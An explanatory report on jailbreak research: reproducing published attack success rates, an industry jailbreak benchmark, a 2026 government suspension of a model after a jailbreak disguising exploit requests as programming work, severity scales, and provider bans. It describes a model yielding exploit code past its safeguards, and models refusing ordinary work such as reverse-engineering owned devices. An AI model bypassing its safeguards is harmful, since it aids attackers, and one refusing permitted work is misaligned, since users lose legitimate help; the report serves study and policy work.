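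| Attack | Target model | Original code available | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | GPT-4 | yes | 62% | 64% |
| TAP | GPT-4o | yes | 94% | 86% |
| SATA-MLM | GPT-4o | yes | 68% | 88% |
| SCP | GPT-4 | no | 92% | 80% |
| ISA | GPT-4.1 | yes | 72% | 56% |

The agents' version of SATA-MLM did better than the original because it handled failed attempts more reliably. Building a stronger attack than the published one is also a failure to reproduce it. For ISA, the main steps of the program matched the original code, and Fang and colleagues suspect that the gap came from details such as message format and the limit on answer length.

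The eight attacks that the agents built from text alone had success rates averaging 4.5 percentage points below the published ones, while the other 22 averaged 2 points above. In a separate experiment, the agents built five attacks both with and without the original code. The average attack success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77% in the papers. The code mostly supplied default settings, retry rules and exact output formats, which papers often leave out. The five attacks included those that had exceeded their published rates by the most, so access to the code may matter less for other attacks.

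The team also corrected errors in only one direction. When an attack fell more than 10 points short of the published rate, another agent looked for mistakes and tried to fix them. Attacks that exceeded the published rate got no such check. For the six attacks checked this way, the average shortfall decreased from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without these repairs, the average for all 30 attacks would have been one or two points below the published rates instead of slightly above them. A stricter replication would finalize the program before comparing its results with the published ones.

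### What matched settings can establish

A close match between the original and repeated success rates is good evidence that a paper and its code describe an attack well enough for others to rebuild it, but it doesn't prove that the rebuilt attack works in the same way. For example, one attack succeeded on every request in both the original study and the repeat. If a model is that easy to jailbreak, even a poor copy might reach 100%.

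Fang and colleagues compared four of the rebuilt programs with the original code by hand and found only minor differences. One of the four still had an attack success rate 13.5 percentage points above the published figure, so nearly identical methods can produce quite different rates.

The match was also less exact than it seems. Three of the original studies had used human judges, whom the team replaced with GPT-4o. The results table lists most of the target models only as "GPT-4" or "GPT-4o", without specifying the snapshot. The tests may also have been small. More than half of the rebuilt rates are even whole percentages, which is consistent with 50 requests per attack. If each study used 50 requests, chance alone could explain even the 16-point difference for ISA.

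Using the original study's settings can also reproduce its mistakes. If a lenient judge made the published ASR too high, the same judge will probably make the repeated ASR too high.

A successful repeat on one model also doesn't show that the attack works on others. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and judge. TAP had succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o in the matched test, but it never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Another attack succeeded on every request to the open-weight model Qwen3-14B but on none to OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

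### Known attacks in a new benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had more trouble. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that they could not reproduce some published success rates. They ran known attacks with their own requests, models and judge, rather than trying to match the original conditions. They point out that studies define success differently, that older models may have been easier to jailbreak, and that an attack tuned to one model may not work on another. This is compatible with the results of Fang and colleagues, because a success rate can be repeatable under the original conditions and still be a poor guide to other conditions.

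The benchmark sends 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, both in plain form and disguised by known attacks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The difference of 7.57 percentage points is called the resilience gap:

resilience gap = unsafe answers under attack − unsafe answers to plain requests

Version 0.5 of the benchmark, published in October 2025, reported a gap of 19.8 points. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller gap is not direct evidence of safer models, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges. The choice of models alone makes a large difference. The three smaller models in the new version had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result, so the five larger ones must have averaged about zero. The 21 points may be slightly too high, because the team used one of the small models to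 generate prompts for one attack and to choose attack settings.

Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognized the attacks and refused, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have missed unsafe answers in an unusual format. The results don't show which explanation is correct. Attacks that encode the request had some of the lowest success rates in the benchmark, but the models may have either refused or been unable to decode the text.

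A model with a negative gap can still be easy to jailbreak, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was in FAR.AI's test, where a public jailbreak worked almost every time. MLCommons averaged only over the attacks it chose, so the average can miss a single other attack that works very well.

The judge's errors make the percentages still less certain. In a comparison with human labels, it classified 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe. These error rates cannot both hold across the benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark than on the labeled answers, but how much lower is unknown. Maple and colleagues advise readers not to treat the percentages as precise.

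### Why a repeat can fail

The simplest obstacle to repeating a result is a model alias that now points to a different snapshot, as happened with "gpt-3.5-turbo" in February 2024. Using the snapshot's exact name avoids this problem, but only if the paper gives the name and the provider still offers the model.

Model retirement is a harder obstacle to repeating published results. OpenAI shut down the GPT-4 snapshot used in JailbreakBench on March 26, 2026, and scheduled the GPT-3.5 snapshot's shutdown for September 28. Seven of the ten snapshots that Liu and colleagues compared had shutdown dates between March and October 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat that comparison in full.

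OpenAI is retiring the models used in most of these repeat tests. Of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt, nine targeted GPT-4, 19 targeted GPT-4o and one targeted GPT-4.1. The last GPT-4 snapshots were due to shut down on October 23, 2026. According to its current schedule, OpenAI will retire the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat 29 of the 30 comparisons through the company's standard service. The first GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, is due to be retired earlier, on December 11, 2026.

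Researchers may have little time to finish their tests before a company retires the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. But it announced the retirements of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

Even if a dated snapshot is still available, the provider may have changed the classifiers around it. The fall from 47% to 5% in JailbreakBench may be an example.

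A report may also leave out a setting that can change which of two attacks looks better. Nguyen and colleagues tested a fictional-scenario attack and a rewriting attack on Vicuna. When rewriting could collect up to 25 answers per request and the fictional scenario only one, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and the fictional scenario on 32%. When the team allowed both attacks up to five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. The team had also reduced the number of separate searches for the rewriting attack, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. A reader who saw only the success rates from one test would not know that the order depended on these settings.

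Some researchers withhold their prompts on purpose. MLCommons does not publish the prompts, code, or names of the specific attacks it uses. It also keeps the judge's component models and instructions secret so that developers cannot tune their models to the judge. Outsiders can read a general description of the benchmark, but they cannot repeat the attacks or the scoring.

### Remedies and their costs

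Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so they avoid most changes by the provider. But many run these models through a hosting company, which can change what it offers. MLCommons selected ten models but tested only eight, because its hosting company changed which models it offered shortly after the selection. Chao and colleagues found that success rates differed by up to 3 percentage points between a hosting service and their own computers. Researchers can instead run the models themselves, though the largest ones need expensive hardware.

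The greater drawback of testing open-weight models on their own is that they lack the classifiers and account monitoring of products such as ChatGPT or Claude. Even a perfectly repeatable result may not show how well an attack would work against those products. To find that out, researchers have to test the products themselves, but providers may forbid such tests or ban the accounts involved.

Testers of closed models can at least request a dated snapshot. This is free and prevents confusion over aliases, but it works only until the model is retired. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for continued access after that date. This could help a well-funded laboratory, but the wider research community could not easily rely on it to check results.

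Saved transcripts remain useful after a model is no longer available. Other researchers can check the judge's scores against the answers and rescore them with a better judge. But they cannot tell from the transcripts whether the attack still works or how often the same prompt would have failed. Transcripts of successful attacks contain harmful material, so publishing them in full can be dangerous.

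Researchers disagree about whether to publish the attack prompts. Chao and colleagues published theirs because the code for most attacks was already public and developers could use the prompts to train safer models. They also argued that most of the information in the models' answers was available through search engines.

Maple and colleagues are more cautious, warning that published prompts make misuse easier, especially of open-weight models. A developer could also train a model on the published prompts and improve its score without making it more resistant to other attacks.

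The case for publishing exact jailbreak prompts is weaker for today's more capable models, which may give harmful help that a search engine would not. But withholding the prompts gives limited protection if the paper describes the method in detail. Fang and colleagues' agents rebuilt eight attacks from text alone, and none fell more than 12 percentage points short of its published success rate. To prevent such rebuilding, researchers would also have to withhold much of the method, which would make their claims harder to check.

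MLCommons tries to solve this problem by keeping the prompts, answers and scores and letting approved auditors and researchers inspect them under controlled conditions. By the time of publication, a member organization had reviewed the attack programs. Everyone else has to trust the reviewers, so this arrangement is more convincing if some of them are independent of the consortium. MLCommons also withholds each model's results for particular kinds of harm until it can report them with margins of error.

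### What a report has to record

Nguyen and colleagues propose a minimum record that would let others check a result. Together with the dates and hosting details that JailbreakBench logs, it includes:

- what counts as a success, and whether the ASR is a share of single answers or of requests with at least one success
- the harmful requests, their source and the rules for choosing them
- the exact model version, the date, the hosting service, the system prompt and the settings for generating answers
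- the version of the attack program, its settings, the number of attempts allowed and the rule for stopping
- every prompt and answer in order, including failed calls and retries
- the results of sending the plain requests as many times as the attack was allowed to try
- the judge's version, instructions and original scores, and any human labels used to check it
- the result for each request, and how much the results varied when the team repeated the whole test

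For closed products, testers should add the type of account and any safeguards they know to have been active.

The study by Nguyen and colleagues does not fully meet this demanding standard. They did not repeat the complete experiment or record the full history of attempts for each request. Many of these records take little effort to keep during a test but may be impossible to recover later, particularly once the provider has retired the model.

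If the prompts are too dangerous to release, researchers can still make a result checkable by publishing the settings and the outcome of each request, keeping the transcripts in a secure archive, and stating who may inspect them. Readers can then recalculate the success rate, and approved reviewers can check whether the model's answers support it.

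## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, a report of a single jailbreak led the US government to use export controls against an AI model for the first time. Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, and ordinary users had no access for almost three weeks. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no standard way to measure a jailbreak's severity.

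### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

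Within days, the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the claim, partly because it defines a jailbreak more narrowly and partly because it questioned the evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company found that Fable 5 had not written some of the published answers, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. The answers Fable 5 did not write may have come from Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.

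Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, separately found a way past the safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. They took a kind of request that Fable 5 would refuse and presented it as ordinary programming work. The model identified several security flaws in the code they gave it and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this finding reached the government. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told Bessent the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of other companies' models also worried him. On June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the company told Herrera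 and Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and that nobody in government had previously described Fable 5 as a threat to national security.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut down both models for everyone, but it kept its other models online.

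Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had ended without an agreement. On June 26, the government allowed a group of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and former White House "AI czar", gave the administration's account in a post on X on June 13. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as writing that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks also accused the company of inconsistency, writing that it had promoted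 Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation and so could hardly dismiss a jailbreak that made the weapon usable (quoted in New Kerala, 2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic also said that the flaws Fable 5 had found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The statement doesn't mention a request to fix or withdraw the model. But Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic argued in calls with the White House that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same. Officials may have understood this as a refusal.

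Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they could not already get.

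However, the researchers tested the technique on code with known flaws that weaker models could also find. The test therefore can't show whether the same disguise, used with other code, would have unlocked discoveries that only Fable 5 could make. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any such ability.

The exploit code also makes the case less clear than Anthropic suggested. In its statement of June 12, Anthropic mentioned only that Fable 5 found flaws, and it later called the results "routine defensive cybersecurity work". But in a list of restricted uses published in July, it classed developing exploits as high-risk and said that Fable 5 should block it. The safeguards had therefore failed to block something they were meant to, even if weaker models could provide the same answer. Sacks judged the jailbreak mainly by the abilities of the model behind the safeguards, while Anthropic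 judged it by what the researchers had obtained.

Many security experts agreed with Anthropic. The company asked Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a former government adviser, to review Amazon's report. Moussouris said she was not being paid, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. She concluded that the model had not bypassed its safeguards, because defenders need it to repair flaws and test the repairs. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that the order took a useful tool from defenders, while attackers could use other models with similar abilities. Many signatories probably use such tools at work, which gives them relevant experience but also an interest in keeping access.

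The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had responded by labeling the company a "supply chain risk". Officials were also unhappy about who had access to Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The administration also distrusted Anthropic's choice of reviewer, and an unnamed official described Moussouris to Axios as a "radical Democrat".

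Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI developers listen to outside testers but dispute how serious their findings are and decide alone how quickly to respond. In the Fable 5 case, the government made that decision instead.

### The new classifier

Anthropic resolved the dispute by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may reveal some information, but not enough to help an attacker. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests and could also find the flaws in the report, so the classifier does little to stop someone from finding them. It would matter more if someone used the technique to look for flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

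The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts or variations it tested, or how well the classifier stops other jailbreaks. *One jailbreak made headlines*, by the security firm 0DIN, counts 11 other techniques that worked on Fable 5 before the shutdown interrupted the firm's tests. 0DIN had counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so Fable 5 was much more resistant. The count doesn't show how harmful the answers were. 0DIN attributes the government's order to Pliny's jailbreak, while Anthropic and Herrera and Nolan trace it to Amazon's report.

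Anthropic had never claimed that the safeguards were perfect. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, cites a jailbreak that Anthropic described when it released Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute had developed it within hours for single exchanges and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. FAR.AI's tests in mid-July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. They are better evidence of its general resistance than the 99% figure because they covered many techniques.

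Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is surprising if the old safeguards were weak enough to justify taking the model offline. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CAISI also independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic didn't say so in its announcement.

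The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic doesn't say how many, and a high detection rate doesn't imply few false alarms. If 100 out of a million requests used the technique, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.1% of the others, it would stop about 99 of the 100, along with about 1,000 harmless requests.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block the technique would make the model less useful for defense. In October, Anthropic's generally available models still blocked most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access with less restrictive classifiers for security professionals who pass a check. But someone who only occasionally needs help with a security problem may not qualify or bother to apply.

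### A scale for jailbreak severity

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale should help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first and give governments a clearer standard for when to act. It borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for almost two decades to rate software flaws.

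The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It speeds up even experts considerably |
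| Breadth | How many kinds of attack the technique works for | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

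An evaluator scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the evaluator rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the evaluator adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Evaluators can raise this level if it seems to understate the danger, for example because the developer cannot fix the problem soon, but cannot lower it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a simple database attack like those in common tutorials gets CJS-0, because the attacker gains nothing new.

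The scale's rating of Amazon's finding depends heavily on capability gain. If Anthropic's tests are representative, the technique gave attackers nothing that weaker models could not provide, so the capability gain would be zero and the rating CJS-0. If officials were right that the technique unlocked dangerous abilities, the rating could be much higher, since it was simple to use and soon became public. The scale might have focused the discussion on a question both sides could test, though it would not have settled the dispute.

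### Reliability and a moving baseline

The CJS scale has no separate criterion for reliability, but an unreliable jailbreak can lose points for ease of weaponization because it needs many retries. It can also lose points for capability gain if only an expert can pick out its good answers.

Retries may be a smaller obstacle than this suggests, because a program can make them with very little human effort. A jailbreak that works in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts, although account monitoring may stop the attacker before then. Evaluators might disagree about whether such a jailbreak is hard to use because it needs many retries or easy because it needs little human effort.

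A jailbreak that rarely works can still be dangerous if a single success is enough to cause harm. Evaluators may therefore raise the level for an especially harmful answer, such as one that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, to show how a rating can change over time. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the rating would have been high. Every security scanner now detects it, so a jailbreak that produces the same answer today gets CJS-0. A published rating therefore needs a date, just as an attack success rate (ASR) does.

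This baseline also affects what counts as a jailbreak. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, some flaws leave that category, so a prompt that counts as a jailbreak in July might not count as one in December, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

The case for a moving baseline is that blocking an answer achieves little if an attacker can easily get it elsewhere. But a moving baseline can also make the industry's weakest safeguards the standard for everyone. If one company releases a capable model that is easy to jailbreak, jailbreaks of other models are rated less severe, even though attackers now have more options. A company could then justify a weak safeguard by pointing to its competitors, and they could do the same.

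### Criticism and other proposals

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, welcomes a common scale but objects that the draft ignores where a model is used. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's computer systems than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS scores have a similar weakness, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recently stopped basing repair deadlines for federal agencies on them. Governments could make the same mistake with the CJS scale if they treated its levels as automatic instructions.

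The newsletter also questions whether AI companies should control a scale that rates the failures of their own products. It suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing its own scoring system for AI. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation. Still, Anthropic's position in June shows the problem, because its model was offline and it also ran the tests that would have made the jailbreak seem minor.

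CNAS proposed different criteria on June 26, before Anthropic published its own. CNAS would rate a jailbreak by how many subjects it works for, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. It would also consider whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in longer conversations and agent tasks, which the CJS scale doesn't rate separately. The CNAS criteria cover biology, chemistry and other fields, while Anthropic's cover only cybersecurity.

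The larger difference is that government bodies would do the rating. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on models from several companies before deciding on a response. In the Fable 5 case, this would have produced a government assessment of whether weaker models could find the same flaws. The response could range from fixing the jailbreak, through verifying users' identities, to cutting off public access in the worst case.

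In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. According to Ferreira, it is also modeled on CVSS, and its criteria resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. An industry-wide system could prevent each company from using its own scale, but the objection that AI companies would be rating themselves would still apply.

### The legal basis of the order

The Commerce Department has not published the legal basis for its order. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let the department impose a license requirement on a company immediately by letter. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein considers this legal basis plausible, but not the one for the "supply chain risk" label.

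Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export is less clear. The user receives the model's answers, but the parameters never leave Anthropic's servers. The government has not traditionally applied export controls to foreigners who use American software online, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Commerce could argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as information needed for a cyberattack. But to justify banning all foreign use, it would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not block such answers, which was the point in dispute.

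Others were more critical. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" and noted that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order cut off a class of people from a service. Commerce lifted the order 18 days after issuing it, without resolving these questions.

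### The precedent for other models

Fable 5's users lost access because of something other people had found and reported. Most users had broken no rule, and many used the model for work unrelated to security. An account ban affects one customer and a classifier blocks particular requests, but the order stopped all use of the model at once.

Anthropic warned that the same standard, if the government applied it to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The warning is well supported, because testers keep finding jailbreaks for even the best-protected models. Resilient Cyber also cites a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they can do, but it means that a government can't reasonably demand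 a model without any jailbreaks. Officials were demanding this in June, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite.

The government could answer that it would apply such a strict standard only to models with exceptional hacking abilities. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

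Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that, as conditions of Fable 5's return, Anthropic also agreed to check its own security for weaknesses, report misuse of its models and coordinate with officials before releasing new ones. The company promised officials early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards.

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models before their release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a review can take up to 30 days, and the order explicitly says it doesn't create a licensing requirement. But on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026) attributes this to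 pressure from the administration. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term norm.

Commentators with different politics concluded that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the arrangement involuntary, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress called it voluntary "in name only". Fortune (2026) wrote that officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went along. The administration denies that it licenses models, and OpenAI formally agreed to its limited release. But after the Fable 5 order, other companies had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing a request.

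In October, Conner (2026) also called the system "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. The administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Conner asks which models it covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The Atlantic Council had recommended that the framework include public criteria for restricting a model already in use. Any such criteria were unpublished in October, so outside testers could not know which jailbreak reports might take another model offline.

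## Terms of use and account bans

The order against Fable 5 cut off every user at once, but providers usually act against one account at a time. The contract that users accept when they sign up gives providers this power. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid users to bypass safeguards, but they differ on when they can act and what a banned user can do about it. Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. OpenAI has admitted closing at least one account by mistake.

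### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside Europe, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", with no exception for research. OpenAI's agreement for business customers contains nearly the same clause. OpenAI first banned circumvention of its security measures in November 2023, when it also introduced a way to appeal account suspensions (Bai, 2023, *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts*).

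Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on November 12, 2026, mentions jailbreaking by name and prohibits users from intentionally bypassing the guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Researchers therefore need Anthropic's agreement before testing the safeguards. The policy is part of the contract under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), so an unauthorized jailbreak is a breach of contract even if it breaks no law. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes in the new version only clarify existing rules.

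The policy's exception for security research allows people to use Claude to test computer systems that they own or have permission to test. It does not cover tests of Claude's own safeguards, which still need Anthropic's authorization.

Anthropic also forbids using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", which may surprise jailbreak researchers. Read literally, this rules out a common research method, in which one model writes the attacks on another company's chatbot. The clause appears among rules against fraud, so Anthropic may not mean it to apply to research, but a careful tester would ask the company first.

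| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Forbidden | Forbidden without prior authorization |
| When the company may act | It determines that a user broke the rules, that the law requires action, or that the use could cause harm | It suspects that a user may have broken the rules |
| What it may do | Suspend or end access, or delete the account | Warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or end access |
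| Reselling access | Forbidden | Forbidden through unauthorized means |

On paper, Anthropic can act against an account on suspicion alone, while OpenAI must first reach a conclusion. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also require the company to act "reasonably and objectively" when it restricts or closes an account, which gives European users a standard they can hold it to in a dispute. The terms for the rest of the world don't include those words.

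### From a flag to an appeal

Enforcement usually starts with software. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the tools used to detect violations, and users can also report each other. Staff "may" review what the software flags, so OpenAI doesn't promise that a person checks every case. In its report to EU regulators for 2024, OpenAI described a system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings automatically.

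Anthropic's policy states that a blocked request is not in itself a violation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the main effect of a flag may be a change of model. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that if a classifier flags a request to Fable or Opus 5.5 as a cybersecurity matter, the tool reruns it on the older Opus 4.8. The session then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back.

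If OpenAI acts against a user, it can send a warning, suspend the account temporarily or close it permanently. Its help page lists attempts to bypass safeguards as a reason for a warning and circumventing security controls as a possible reason for closure. OpenAI doesn't have to take these steps in order, and it offers a warning and a chance to correct the problem only for some violations.

Anthropic also sends warnings. For companies that build products on Claude, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties these warnings to the amount of violating traffic across the whole account, so a company could get one because of what its customers typed.

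OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals. OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email that announces its decision, and its *UK Online Safety Act* page gives a target of 10 business days for a review. It may also penalize people who misuse the process, for example by sending clearly unfounded complaints. At Anthropic, users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and the company warns that replies currently take longer than normal.

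Flagged conversations can still be useful to a provider after it has acted on them. OpenAI's terms let the company use people's prompts and the model's answers to enforce its rules. A separate privacy policy covers how it handles personal data.

Anthropic promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, as well as situations in which a minor may be in imminent danger. It makes no such promise about jailbreaks, but it answers lawful requests for data from the police and governments. OpenAI sometimes shares information with other companies. After it disabled accounts that Russian-speaking users had used to develop malware, it shared technical indicators of the activity with industry partners, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. This can help other companies recognize the same people if they switch services.

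### How many accounts Anthropic bans

Anthropic publishes the number of bans and appeals for each half-year. The latest figures are in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the table adds those from the January 2026 and August 2025 editions and from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
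| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These figures don't measure how many people lost their accounts for jailbreaking. Anthropic also bans accounts for other violations of its terms and for sign-ups from countries where it doesn't offer Claude. One person can also create many accounts, so 11.4 million bans may represent far fewer people.

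Appeals grew about as fast as bans, but successful appeals grew much faster. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The dates of bans and appeals also don't match exactly, because someone banned in December may appeal in January.

The number of wrongful bans in early 2026 was probably somewhere between 42,000 and about 1.2 million. The higher figure assumes that the 11% also applies to people who did not appeal. It is probably far too high, since someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The lower figure is probably too low, because some wrongly banned users give up and others may lose their appeals.

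OpenAI's pages on enforcement and appeals describe the process but don't give the number of bans or appeals. Outsiders therefore can't use them to judge how accurate its bans are, and much of the public evidence about mistakes comes from individual complaints.

### Banned for taking apart a television

In the fall of 2026, many people used AI agents to reverse-engineer devices they owned, working out how the devices functions from their finished software. The tool Reverse Engineer Anything used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, for this work. People replaced the software on their smart TVs and revived gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned. On November 10, Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that Claude was refusing such requests and that OpenAI had restricted or banned some users' accounts.

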